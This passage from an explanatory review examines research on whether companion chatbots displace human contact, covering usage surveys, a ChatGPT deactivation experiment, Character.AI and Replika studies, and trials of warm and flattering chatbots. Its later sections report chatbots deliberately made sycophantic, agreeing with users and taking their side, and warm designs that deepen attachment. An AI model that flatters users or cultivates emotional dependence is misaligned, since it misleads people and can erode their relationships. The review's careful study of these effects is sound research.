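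The surveys' questions probably explain more of the difference. Kirk and colleagues' product figures cover only people who had used AI for company or support, so they exclude anyone who tried Character.AI purely for fun. Kirk and colleagues also put chatbots built into other apps and games in a separate category. Some of Enock and Margetts's respondents may have counted those chatbots, or confiding in ChatGPT.

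Trying a companion app is also much more common than relying on one. Among Enock and Margetts's respondents who said they had used an AI companion, 31% had done so only once or twice, while 44% used one at least weekly, including 7.6% who used one daily. The daily users were about 1.5% of the full sample, or roughly 31 people, which is too few to say much about who they are.

If most companionship use happens on general assistants, studies of Replika and Character.AI describe an unusual minority of users who chose a product made for company.

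### Age, gender and other differences

Companionship use is most common among young adults, but people in their thirties and forties are not far behind. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives these shares of all adults in each age group:

| Use | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
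| Companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

So far, very few people over 65 use chatbots for company, although housebound older people with nobody else to talk to are central to the case for companion chatbots. Associations that depend on retired volunteers therefore have little to fear from their current members' chatbot use. But if Putnam was right that civic decline happens largely as less active generations replace older ones, the habits of people under 30 matter more than what they now contribute to committees.

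*About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports another Pew survey, in which 12% of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Searching for information (57%) and schoolwork (54%) were far more common. These figures can be consistent with the estimate that roughly three-quarters of American teenagers have tried an AI companion, because that estimate could include teenagers who used one once for a few minutes and never sought support from it.

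Among the weekly chatbot users Enock and Margetts surveyed, men had 32% lower odds than other respondents of seeking personal and emotional support from chatbots, but 51% higher odds of using them for role-play. The odds of seeking support were 26% lower for each extra ten years of age. Respondents with a degree had 86% higher odds of using chatbots for practical tasks, but there was no detectable difference by degree in seeking support or role-play.

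Kirk and colleagues found that people who used AI heavily for any purpose had about eleven times the odds of having used it for company or support. This fits Shi and colleagues' argument that people often begin confiding in general assistants by accident, since someone who uses one all day has more chances to do so. Another possible explanation is that people who enjoy talking to chatbots use them more for everything.

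Neither British team used relationship status to predict companionship use, so their results can't show whether single people are more likely than married people to turn to chatbots for company.

### How 2% of messages can come from 20% of users

OpenAI and Anthropic have each analysed conversations with their general assistants and found that at most a few per cent are for companionship or emotional support. This is compatible with the surveys, because a large share of people could each have only a few such conversations.

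Suppose that 100 people each send a chatbot 100 messages a week, and 20 of them sometimes use it for emotional support, the same proportion as among chatbot users in Pew's survey. If those 20 send an average of ten such messages a week, emotional support accounts for 200 of the 10,000 messages, or 2%. The company's figure would be 2% and the survey's would be 20%, and both would be right because the company counts messages and the survey counts people.

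The twenty people could also differ widely around the average of ten, and neither the 2% nor the 20% would show it. If eighteen of them sent five supportive or companionable messages each and the other two sent 55 each, those two would account for 110 of the 200.

For the same reason, a fall in emotional support's share of messages doesn't mean people are relying on chatbots less for company. If everyone in this example doubled their use of the chatbot for work, emotional support would fall to about 1% of messages, even though people confided in it as much as before. AI companies' analyses of general assistants also leave out Replika and Character.AI, where companionship presumably makes up much more of the traffic.

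ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so even 1% of them would be over four million people. That would be enough to concern mental health services, but spread across the world, it would mean very few people in any one town.

### The heaviest users

The most detailed evidence on heavy users comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied about 6,000 "power users" of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. A power user was anyone who, on at least one day, was among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages. The study began in late 2024, soon after the feature came out, and its power users mostly spoke English.

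To protect privacy, the researchers used software to search the transcripts for emotional signs, such as loneliness, requests for support, affection towards the chatbot or the chatbot's use of pet names. For most power users, most of these signs appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations. Among the top tenth of users for each sign, the software detected it regularly, and for a few people it did so in more than half of their conversations.

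These people were classed as power users because they talked to ChatGPT a lot, so the result suggests that even very heavy use is usually for something other than company. Pew also found that 16% of American adults use chatbots at least several times a day, four times the share who ever use them for companionship. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of emotional reliance.

Phang and colleagues ranked users separately for each sign, so the tenth who most often sounded lonely may not be the same people as the tenth who most often expressed affection. The software could also make errors, such as mistaking someone dictating a sad short story for someone describing their own life.

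Phang and colleagues also compared the power users with randomly chosen users of the voice feature. The power users showed every sign more often, some of them more than twice as often. But the two groups gave broadly similar survey answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did. Voice users in general are unusual too, since most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

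Among power users with at least fourteen days of activity, these signs mostly stayed level or declined over time, and rose only in a small group. This suggests that confiding in a chatbot isn't strongly habit-forming for everyone. By contrast, among the continuing Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, more described their use as companionship after a year. Phang and colleagues tracked people for only about three months, so they could have missed a slow change. They also couldn't tell whether those who became more emotional were responding to the chatbot or to events in their lives.

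The same project included a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Most used it for little more than the required total of 140 minutes, but a few used it for much longer. The 10% who used it most reported socialising less and depending more on the chatbot emotionally by the end. Because participants chose how much extra time to spend, this doesn't show that the chatbot caused either change.

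The researchers did randomly assign the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation. The most common combination in the top tenth was a voice with an engaging personality and no set topic. This is some evidence that design can create heavy users, as critics of the companies' incentives suspect. But the top tenth was only about 98 people spread over nine combinations, so chance could have played a part. Participants who were lonelier at the start also tended to show more emotional signs in their conversations, as we would expect from selection.

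### What public posts can and can't add

Researchers who can't see companies' data often turn to Reddit, where the most attached users are easy to find. When Character.AI went down on 10 June, the AI Security Institute found that posts in one Reddit community rose to more than thirty times the usual rate of about 33 an hour. Many posters described anxiety, restlessness or other symptoms of withdrawal. The community had about 2.5 million members, so even a thousand posts in an hour would have come from at most one member in 2,500.

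*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven communities devoted to AI companions. More than 60% came from the Replika community, although the Character.AI community had over eighteen times as many members. This was partly because the study included only popular posts from the Character.AI community, which may well be more dramatic than typical ones.

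*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* uses quotations from 3,930 posts that seemed relevant to teenagers, selected from an initial 895,600. The search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or damage to someone's social life. That makes sense in a study of overreliance, but it means that the proportion of unhappy teenagers in the sample can't be used to estimate the proportion among users. Although the posts are good evidence that severe dependence exists, they don't reliably show how common it is.

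### The figures still missing

The surveys record how often people use chatbots, but not for how long. A daily Replika user might spend two minutes or three hours on it, and only the longer use could easily displace an evening at a club. The companies that run companion apps could measure this time from their own records, but outside researchers lack independent logs from the apps. Phang and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, could study ChatGPT users closely because the company supplied the data. An independent study would need access to a random sample of accounts, including those of people who soon stopped using the app.

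There is also no good measure of change over time. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) presented Enock and Margetts's findings as a rising trend, but the findings came from a single survey. They can't be compared with Kirk and colleagues' figures to show a trend, because the questions differ. Pew found that the share of Americans using chatbots for any purpose rose from about a third in August 2024 to about half in February 2026. Companionship use has probably grown too, but measuring how fast would require asking new national samples the same question every year.

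Time diaries would help most in finding out whether chatbots displace time with other people. Putnam used them as evidence that Americans were visiting each other less, but none yet seems to record chatbot use as a separate activity. A useful diary would have to record the purpose of each conversation as well as its length, since half an hour with ChatGPT might be spent on a tax return or a break-up. It would also need to record what else the person was doing, because people can talk to a chatbot on the bus, in bed or while sitting with friends.

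## Whether chatbot use takes time from other people

In a summer 2026 experiment, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more people in person than those who gave them up for a day, and became slightly less lonely. This is the best evidence that chatbots reduce in-person contact, but most participants used ChatGPT for work and errands, not for company. The evidence on companionship use is weaker. A year-long survey found that the most enthusiastic users of Character.AI spent less time with other people, while two trials that assigned people to daily chatbot conversations found no clear effect on their social lives.

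### Two weeks without AI

For their deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users through Prolific. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, have used it for at least a month and browse mainly in Chrome. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and 2,895 were. That requirement excluded anyone who would have wanted more money, probably including many of those who relied on AI most.

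The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to the fourteen-day group and 319 to the one-day group. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, which would also show messages sent from a phone. It couldn't detect the use of other assistants on a phone, so the researchers relied on people to report it. Of the 263 people in the fourteen-day group who completed the final survey of the trial period, 214 had kept to the ban throughout. The main results count the others as if they had too, and so probably understate the effect of a complete break.

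The table shows how much more the fourteen-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions, from the main surveys | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions per day, from daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
| Support from other people | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No, narrowly |
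| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | No |

The row on time spent socialising is the most direct test of whether chatbots take time from other people, but its result is among the least certain. If giving up AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about eight times in a hundred. The data are compatible with anything from a very slight fall in time spent socialising to a rise of over a quarter of a standard deviation.

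However, the gap between the groups widened significantly, by 0.024 standard deviations a day if the reported trend is a daily one. If the increase was linear, the groups barely differed at the start and differed by roughly 0.3 standard deviations by the end. A gradual increase is plausible because arranging a dinner takes a few days, and getting back into the habit of ringing people may take longer. But the trend could also reflect participants' expectations. They knew they had given up AI, and a survey asked them every day how many people they had seen, so by the second week some may have been looking for an improvement or making one happen.

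Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3, and every average effect they found was smaller. Studies tend to overestimate effects that are too small for them to detect reliably, because such an effect is most likely to reach statistical significance when chance has inflated it. The true effect on loneliness could easily be half the estimate.

More people dropped out of the one-day group, but the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers had planned to compare only the first and last surveys but instead used all of them, and the original method gave similar results. An OpenAI grant helped pay the participants, though the researchers had already decided to study ChatGPT, and the company had no part in the design or analysis.

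### Asking a person instead

About 84% of the participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Four-fifths of the participants had used AI socially at some point, but social use was a small part of their overall use and seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

Participants had used the assistant for tasks such as writing emails and comparing vacuum cleaners. Zhao and colleagues suspect that those who gave it up saw more people because they had to ask others for help again. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. If so, the assistant had removed some of their reasons for talking to friends rather than replacing friends as company.

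The participants' own accounts give this only modest support. The researchers used software to sort the fourteen-day group's comments, and 7.7% (about twenty people) explicitly described turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. 9.2% mentioned having free time or fewer distractions, and 8.5% said they felt more present in conversations. About 42% thought their social interactions had improved, about as many noticed little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed results. These percentages come only from people who gave up AI for two weeks, so we don't know how many in the other group would also have said their social lives had improved in that time.

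Other results make it doubtful that lost time is the main explanation. The fall in loneliness was unrelated to how long people had used AI each day, but if lost time were the main cause, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. The fall was larger among people who had had their accounts longer. This fits the argument by Shi and colleagues that turning to a chatbot becomes a habit, although they were writing about emotional support. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years may no longer think to ask their brother-in-law about car insurance. Alternatively, early adopters may differ from later ones in some way that made them respond more to the break.

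Losing access to AI didn't detectably lengthen the participants' working day, which also counts against the argument that people spend the time AI saves them with friends. But the length of the working day isn't a good test of whether AI saves time, because an employee with fixed hours who loses ChatGPT works the same hours and gets less done.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 people answered another survey. The fourteen-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group and reported using AI less. ChatGPT's records for the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use, so some participants may have overestimated how much they had cut back. The follow-up didn't measure time with other people, so it doesn't show whether the extra contact lasted.

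This experiment matters to the concern about civic life because far more people use chatbots for tasks than for companionship. If asking ChatGPT for help reduces contact with other people, the effect could reach many people who don't think of a chatbot as a friend.

Asking a chatbot instead of a person might also affect social capital in a way that critics of companion chatbots rarely discuss. Putnam's generalised reciprocity depends on people doing each other favours. Someone who asks a neighbour how to bleed a radiator owes the neighbour a small favour and knows whom to ask next time. Asking ChatGPT creates no such obligation. This is speculation, though. The participants mentioned family, friends and colleagues, and talking more with a sister about a recipe is very different from joining the parish council. Zhao and colleagues measured social contact and support, not association membership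 or trust in strangers.

### A year with Character.AI

The participants in Zhang and colleagues' surveys were much more likely to want company from a chatbot. They had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters before the first survey, and they answered the second about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person (the coefficient of −0.17 discussed earlier), as did those who described their use as companionship (−0.14) and those who felt freer to confide in a chatbot (−0.15).

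These figures don't directly show that chatbots take time from people, because neither side of the comparison measures quite what it seems to. Only one of the seven questions used to measure intensity is about how long people spend chatting each day. Others cover how many chatbots they could talk to about private matters, whether they are proud of using them and whether they would be sorry to lose them. A high score therefore reflects attachment as well as time. In the second survey, the average answer on time was between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes" a day, which is too short for most users to have given up whole evenings with friends for a chatbot.

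One question measured time spent with other people over the past week, with six possible answers ranging from under ten minutes a day to more than three hours. It counted time with colleagues and classmates as well as friends. A receptionist who talks to patients all day and then uses Character.AI at home would be in the top category. A student whose time with other people fell from eight hours a day to four would stay in that category.

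Intensity of chatbot use did not strongly predict time with people, either. Being male was associated with a larger reduction (−0.22). Together, intensity, gender, age and the other factors in the analysis explained less than 10% of the variation.

The survey took a year, but the researchers asked about time in person only at the end, so the link between chatbot use and time with people is a snapshot. They also didn't adjust this comparison for how lonely or contented people had been a year earlier. Someone who saw less of their classmates after graduating and then started talking to Character.AI more would look the same in the data as someone who started talking to it more and then saw less of other people.

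Zhang and colleagues checked whether the timing of chatbot use mattered for wellbeing by combining answers from two surveys to estimate use at points between them. Use closer to the second survey was more strongly linked to wellbeing at that survey than earlier use was. If chatbots slowly wear down people's social lives, we might expect earlier use to matter at least as much. The pattern could mean that people's current circumstances affect both their chatbot use and their mood, though it would also appear if chatbots did harm quickly.

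Only 37% of the original participants answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, mainly because about 700 of them had left Prolific and the researchers couldn't contact them. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return, so heavy users who were doing well were the least likely to return. If those people also had busy social lives, their absence would make intensive use look more isolating than it is. The researchers corrected for the characteristics they had measured, but that can't recover the missing people's answers about their friends.

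The association does not come only from people who had stopped using chatbots. Among those who returned, 108 had stopped, and the main analysis counted their use as zero, so they could have produced the whole association if they alone had full social lives. But the researchers found much the same pattern among the 331 people who were still using chatbots.

### Why choosing to chat more is not a fair test

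Random assignment should avoid these problems, and Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. This was the four-week trial of 981 people whose heaviest users Phang and colleagues described. Each person got one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers then measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

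The assigned conditions did not significantly affect any of the four outcomes. People assigned to have personal conversations with ChatGPT for a month did not socialise detectably less than people assigned impersonal topics. This is some evidence against the idea that confiding in a chatbot quickly reduces people's need for friends.

The trial doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because everyone in it used one. If daily chats with ChatGPT had cut every participant's time with friends by an hour a week, comparing the nine groups would not have revealed it. Participants as a whole did report slightly less socialising by the end, with a coefficient of −0.02. But as Guingrich and Graziano (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, there was no group without a chatbot, so this might reflect a change in the wider population unrelated to ChatGPT.

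Fang and colleagues found that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This doesn't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes, because the researchers randomly assigned the engaging voice but not the amount of use.

Suppose two participants have the same version of ChatGPT and the same kind of conversation, but one participant's flatmate moves out in the first week. She sees fewer people, feels lonelier and talks to ChatGPT for longer than the other participant, who has an ordinary month. Across hundreds of people, events like this would make longer use correlate with loneliness and less company even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Asking how lonely people were on the first day wouldn't solve the problem, because the flatmate wouldn't have left yet. Fang cautioned against concluding that more use necessarily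 does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

If the extra minutes caused the harm, the versions of ChatGPT that kept people talking longest should have produced worse results. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common combination among the heaviest users, yet the conditions didn't differ significantly in their effects. This is a weak test, because most people in every group did little more than the required five minutes a day. Even if those roughly 35 minutes a week had all come out of time with friends, a survey could easily have missed the loss.

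### Replika compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano, psychologists at Princeton, ran a trial with the comparison group that Fang's lacked. They asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and averaged more than six days a week. The analysis covered the 155 who finished.

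The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", an 18-question measure that includes belonging to a community and enjoying doing things with other people. They also did not differ in how they thought the daily activity had affected their relationships with family and friends.

The one difference was that the Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect than the word-game group, both after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two (1.94 against 1.49). The "social snack" argument predicts the opposite, that chatting with Replika would satisfy people's appetite for company and leave them wanting less of it.

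This could mean that chatbots encourage people to seek each other out, but the questions were about whether people wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now". Someone who says yes may be looking forward to seeing friends or may be missing them. The difference had also disappeared by the final day. Guingrich and Graziano mention an earlier five-week study in which people encouraged to talk to chatbots about their lives increasingly said they liked spending time with others, but that result also concerns what people wanted rather than whom they saw.

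Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships. By the final day, the correlation was 0.71, which is very strong for this kind of research. But seeing Replika as humanlike was not significantly correlated with the separate measure of social health. Some participants in the other group saw their word games as humanlike, and in the first week they also tended to say that the games had helped their social lives. Some people may give more positive answers in general, which is another reason for caution about surveys that ask users whether a chatbot has helped them.

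The trial's main weakness is its size. With fewer than 80 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.10, the size of the effect on loneliness in the deactivation experiment, would take about 1,600 people in each group. The failure to find an effect therefore rules out large changes but doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding.

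Word games were a sensible comparison for isolating the effect of talking to something that talks back, because both groups spent the same ten minutes alone with a screen. But the trial therefore couldn't detect any harm caused by spending that time alone, since Wordle and Replika would take the same amount of time away from friends. The researchers also didn't count the hours people spent with others, so a participant could have seen less of their friends and remained just as pleased with them.

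In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who responded said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the Wordle players. But the trial paid people to try Replika. Those who download it themselves and still use it a year later are likely to respond to it differently.

### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Chatbot use | Length | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
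| Zhao and colleagues | Established ChatGPT users, mostly instrumental | Stopped, after using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day | 14 days | People who stopped for one day |
| Zhang and colleagues | Established Character.AI users | As much as they liked | About a year | Lighter users and people who had quit |
| Fang and colleagues | People who agreed to use ChatGPT daily | At least 5 minutes a day | 28 days | Other versions of ChatGPT and other topics |
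| Guingrich and Graziano | People who agreed to a daily task | At least 10 minutes a day with Replika | 21 days | People playing word games |

Given these differences, the studies don't really conflict. The clearest difference is that some studies had people start using chatbots, while Zhao and colleagues had existing users stop. Using a chatbot for a few minutes a day for three or four weeks gives a new habit little chance to replace old ones. Zhao and colleagues found the largest effects among people who had used chatbots the longest. If it takes a year or two for someone to stop asking friends for help, trials that introduce people to chatbots won't detect that change unless they last that long.

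The studies also used different comparison groups, so they measured different effects. The deactivation experiment measured the combined effect of everything that changes when someone stops using AI, including free time, fewer distractions and the need to ask other people for help. Guingrich and Graziano tested only what Replika adds to ten minutes alone with a screen. Fang and colleagues tested whether one kind of chat is worse than another. A chatbot could easily reduce contact with friends and still produce no difference in either of these last two trials.

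The two trials found no effect, and the short time people spent chatting probably explains less of that than it seems to. Zhao and colleagues found that the effect on loneliness didn't depend on daily hours. But everyone in their experiment had been using ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, so their results don't show whether five minutes is too little to matter.

Of the four, only the deactivation experiment gives good evidence of displacement, and the effect it found was small. The Character.AI survey and Fang and colleagues' finding about people who chose to chat more are compatible with displacement, but selection could explain both just as well. Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, provides independent evidence of selection. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went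 on to use chatbots more for company, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. The link from increased use to greater loneliness, mentioned earlier, came from a single question about emotional isolation.

Complementarity has the least support. The only result in its favour from these four studies is the Replika users' stronger desire for company, which lasted two weeks at most. In the deactivation experiment, taking AI away increased contact on average instead of reducing it, although some participants said their social interactions got worse or were mixed.

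The exceptions might be more common among people who use chatbots mainly for company. ChatGPT users with families and colleagues had other people to ask when they lost access. A widower who talks to Replika because his friends have died might watch television instead if he lost access. Nobody has yet run a deactivation experiment with people like him, and the result from ChatGPT users is a poor guide to what he would do.

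## Whether chatbots change what people expect from each other

A chatbot could weaken a relationship without taking any time from it. Suppose Nora still rings her sister every Sunday, but also confides in a chatbot that answers at once and always takes her side. Her sister may start to seem slow or unsympathetic by comparison, although she hasn't changed.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots change what people expect from each other. In a three-week trial in 2026, people who discussed personal problems with a flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social contact than people who used a neutral one, though they spent about as much time with others. But the trial's main results don't show how either group compared with people who used no chatbot.

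*The Arc of Artificial Romance* describes young adults who judged human partners against an AI one. Some came to expect a partner to be obedient, or to give as much emotional support as the AI did. Higher standards aren't always harmful, since they might lead someone to leave a partner who treats them badly. But no person can be available and attentive at every hour, so some of these standards are impossible to meet.

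### What a flattering chatbot provides

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 American adults. The researchers gave GPT-4o two sets of instructions. The flattering version agreed with users and supported their views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a second step removed any leftover praise. Both versions had the same instructions on tone, so the comparison mostly separates the effect of agreement from that of friendliness.

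The researchers first asked 228 people what support they would want with a personal problem. People wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from AI (by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations), but there was no clear difference for practical advice. Another 391 people then discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots. They rated the flattering one higher on the two kinds of support that the first group had wanted more from someone close (by 0.54 standard deviations for understanding and 0.73 for recognition), but no better on practical advice.

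In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, talked to a chatbot about a problem they had, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected to have to work harder to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations).

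The second result fits the "social snack" argument better than a change in expectations, because someone who has finished discussing a subject has less reason to ring a friend about it. A chat with another friend might have had the same effect. The study had no group that skipped the chatbot, and the researchers didn't check how the real conversation went, which may have been better than participants expected.

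### Three weeks of personal advice

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had twelve conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The rest had no chatbot to talk to. Participants didn't know which version they had, so their expectations are unlikely to explain differences in the chatbots' effects.

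The flattering group rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move the middle person in a ranking of 100 down about eight places. The study detected no difference in how much time the groups spent with others. Three weeks may be too short for mild dissatisfaction to change how often people meet, and the year-long survey by Zhang and colleagues can't show whether it would do so later.

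The group given the flattering chatbot also became keener to take personal problems to it. They still preferred to ask friends and family, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did on a seven-point scale.

Ibrahim and colleagues do not compare any of these results with the no-AI group. They measured satisfaction and social time in weekly surveys, but the no-AI group took only the first and last surveys. The weekly advice question was about each participant's own chatbot, so people without one could not have answered it.

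How to interpret the average satisfaction of 5.51 with the flattering chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one depends on what people would have averaged without a chatbot. If they would have averaged 5.70, flattery lowered satisfaction and the neutral chatbot had no effect. If they would have averaged 5.51, flattery had no effect and the neutral chatbot raised satisfaction, perhaps by getting people to consider a friend's side of a quarrel. If they would have averaged 5.90, both chatbots lowered satisfaction. Techno Sapiens' *New study*, a newsletter item, reports that "those in the AI condition" became less satisfied, but a comparison between two chatbots can't show that.

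Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. Of the study's four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice clearly changed. Flattery did not significantly affect how much people felt understood by others, how humble they were about their own opinions or how highly they rated themselves.

If people had begun to judge their friends more harshly, we would expect them to feel less understood by those friends. The estimated drop was 0.08 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. Their view of the chatbot changed more clearly. The neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by AI, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the flattering group.

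Ibrahim and colleagues calculate that this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the gap depends partly on how understood people felt by their friends, and people who felt more understood would tend to be more satisfied with those friends whatever the chatbot did. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that people were comparing their friends with the chatbot.

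The results on humility bear on Turkle's argument that frictionless company makes people worse at handling disagreement. Over three weeks, flattery made no detectable difference to humility. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or see that person's perspective less. But Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a study in the journal Science in which flattering advice made people less likely to apologise and more convinced that they were right. Willingness to apologise seems more relevant to serving on a committee than satisfaction with friends, but neither team studied people working in a group.

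### Whom people say they would turn to

Shi and colleagues report that after a month of daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, preference for human support fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The figures come from a trial by Fang and colleagues. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said before and after the trial whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". The options were a chatbot, a person online, a person face to face and no preference, and participants could tick more than one.

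| Assigned topic | Chose a person, before and after | Chose a chatbot, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% → 72.3% | 31.6% → 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 80.5% → 75.1% | 24.9% → 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% → 81.6% | 20.2% → 19.0% |

The changes are in percentage points, so about ten in every hundred people stopped ticking a human option. They did not necessarily replace people with AI, because respondents could tick both, and some may have moved from "a person" to "no preference". In the personal group, the two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 14% ticked both at the start and at least 15% at the end. After a month, far more people still chose a human than a chatbot.

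The difference between topics is good evidence that personal conversations, and not just daily use, shifted these answers. However, the personal group was already much keener on chatbots at the start (31.6% against 20.2% in the non-personal group), a gap that random assignment would rarely produce. The researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so perhaps people who disliked confiding in AI were more likely to drop out of the personal group. The analysis adjusted for initial preference for AI, but such dropouts could still have made the shift look larger than it would be in the general population.

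People may also act differently from the preferences they state. Nora might tick "chatbot" on a survey and still ring her sister after a bad day because her sister knows the people involved. Participants' preferences changed within a month, but those assigned personal topics did not report socialising detectably less than the others.

Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation of extra validation. This fits the findings on flattery, but participants who shared more problems showed almost the same pattern. A chatbot can only validate feelings that someone has expressed, so sharing more problems may explain both the validation and the later preference.

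Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then talked with one or the other, assigned at random, for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that choosing one kind of confidant makes people more likely to choose the same kind again.

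The participants' original choices suggest that most of the difference came from the human conversations. Among those who went on to talk to the AI, about 68% had wanted an AI beforehand, and that share barely changed. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. These comparisons are rough because the wording of the question changed slightly in between.

People who talked to a stranger also found the experience less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. Those who had asked for a human got less emotional support than they had hoped for, perhaps because the listeners wrote only about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote 57. Even so, talking to an ordinary stranger for five minutes made people more willing to confide in one again. If people turn to chatbots because they fear judgment, some human contact may be enough to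 correct that fear.

### Attachment grew while enjoyment faded

Kirk and colleagues tested a different aspect of design, which they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had its own experiences and shows a personal interest in the user. The researchers altered the internal calculations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce this behaviour at five strengths, from cold and formal to very warm, with the unaltered model in the middle.

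The 2,028 British participants talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference for warmer versions |
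|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Feeling connected to it and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People tired of the warm chatbots and gradually grew to like the cold ones. Over the month, people also felt less understood, especially by the warmer versions, yet sadder at parting. Early excitement often fades in human friendships too, but friends usually come to understand each other better.

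About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every eleven who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot rather than politics with a cold one. "Dependence" may be too strong a word, because people can be sad to lose a chatbot without being unable to do without it. The researchers measured wanting by sadness when conversations ended, and that rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

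Using a warmer chatbot for four weeks made no detectable difference to emotional health or to social health, a measure that combined loneliness with social connectedness. The warmer versions are unlikely to have left people's social health more than about 0.02 standard deviations worse than the colder ones did. This is fairly strong evidence that a warm chatbot doesn't quickly harm people's relationships, at least compared with a cold one. It doesn't rule out the small fall in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, because warmth is not the same as agreement and half of Kirk's participants talked about politics.

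People who discussed personal matters with the AI ended the month with slightly lower emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than a separate group who talked to the AI only once, so personal conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm. This second comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people between those two groups.

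### Whether a less flattering chatbot would avoid the harm

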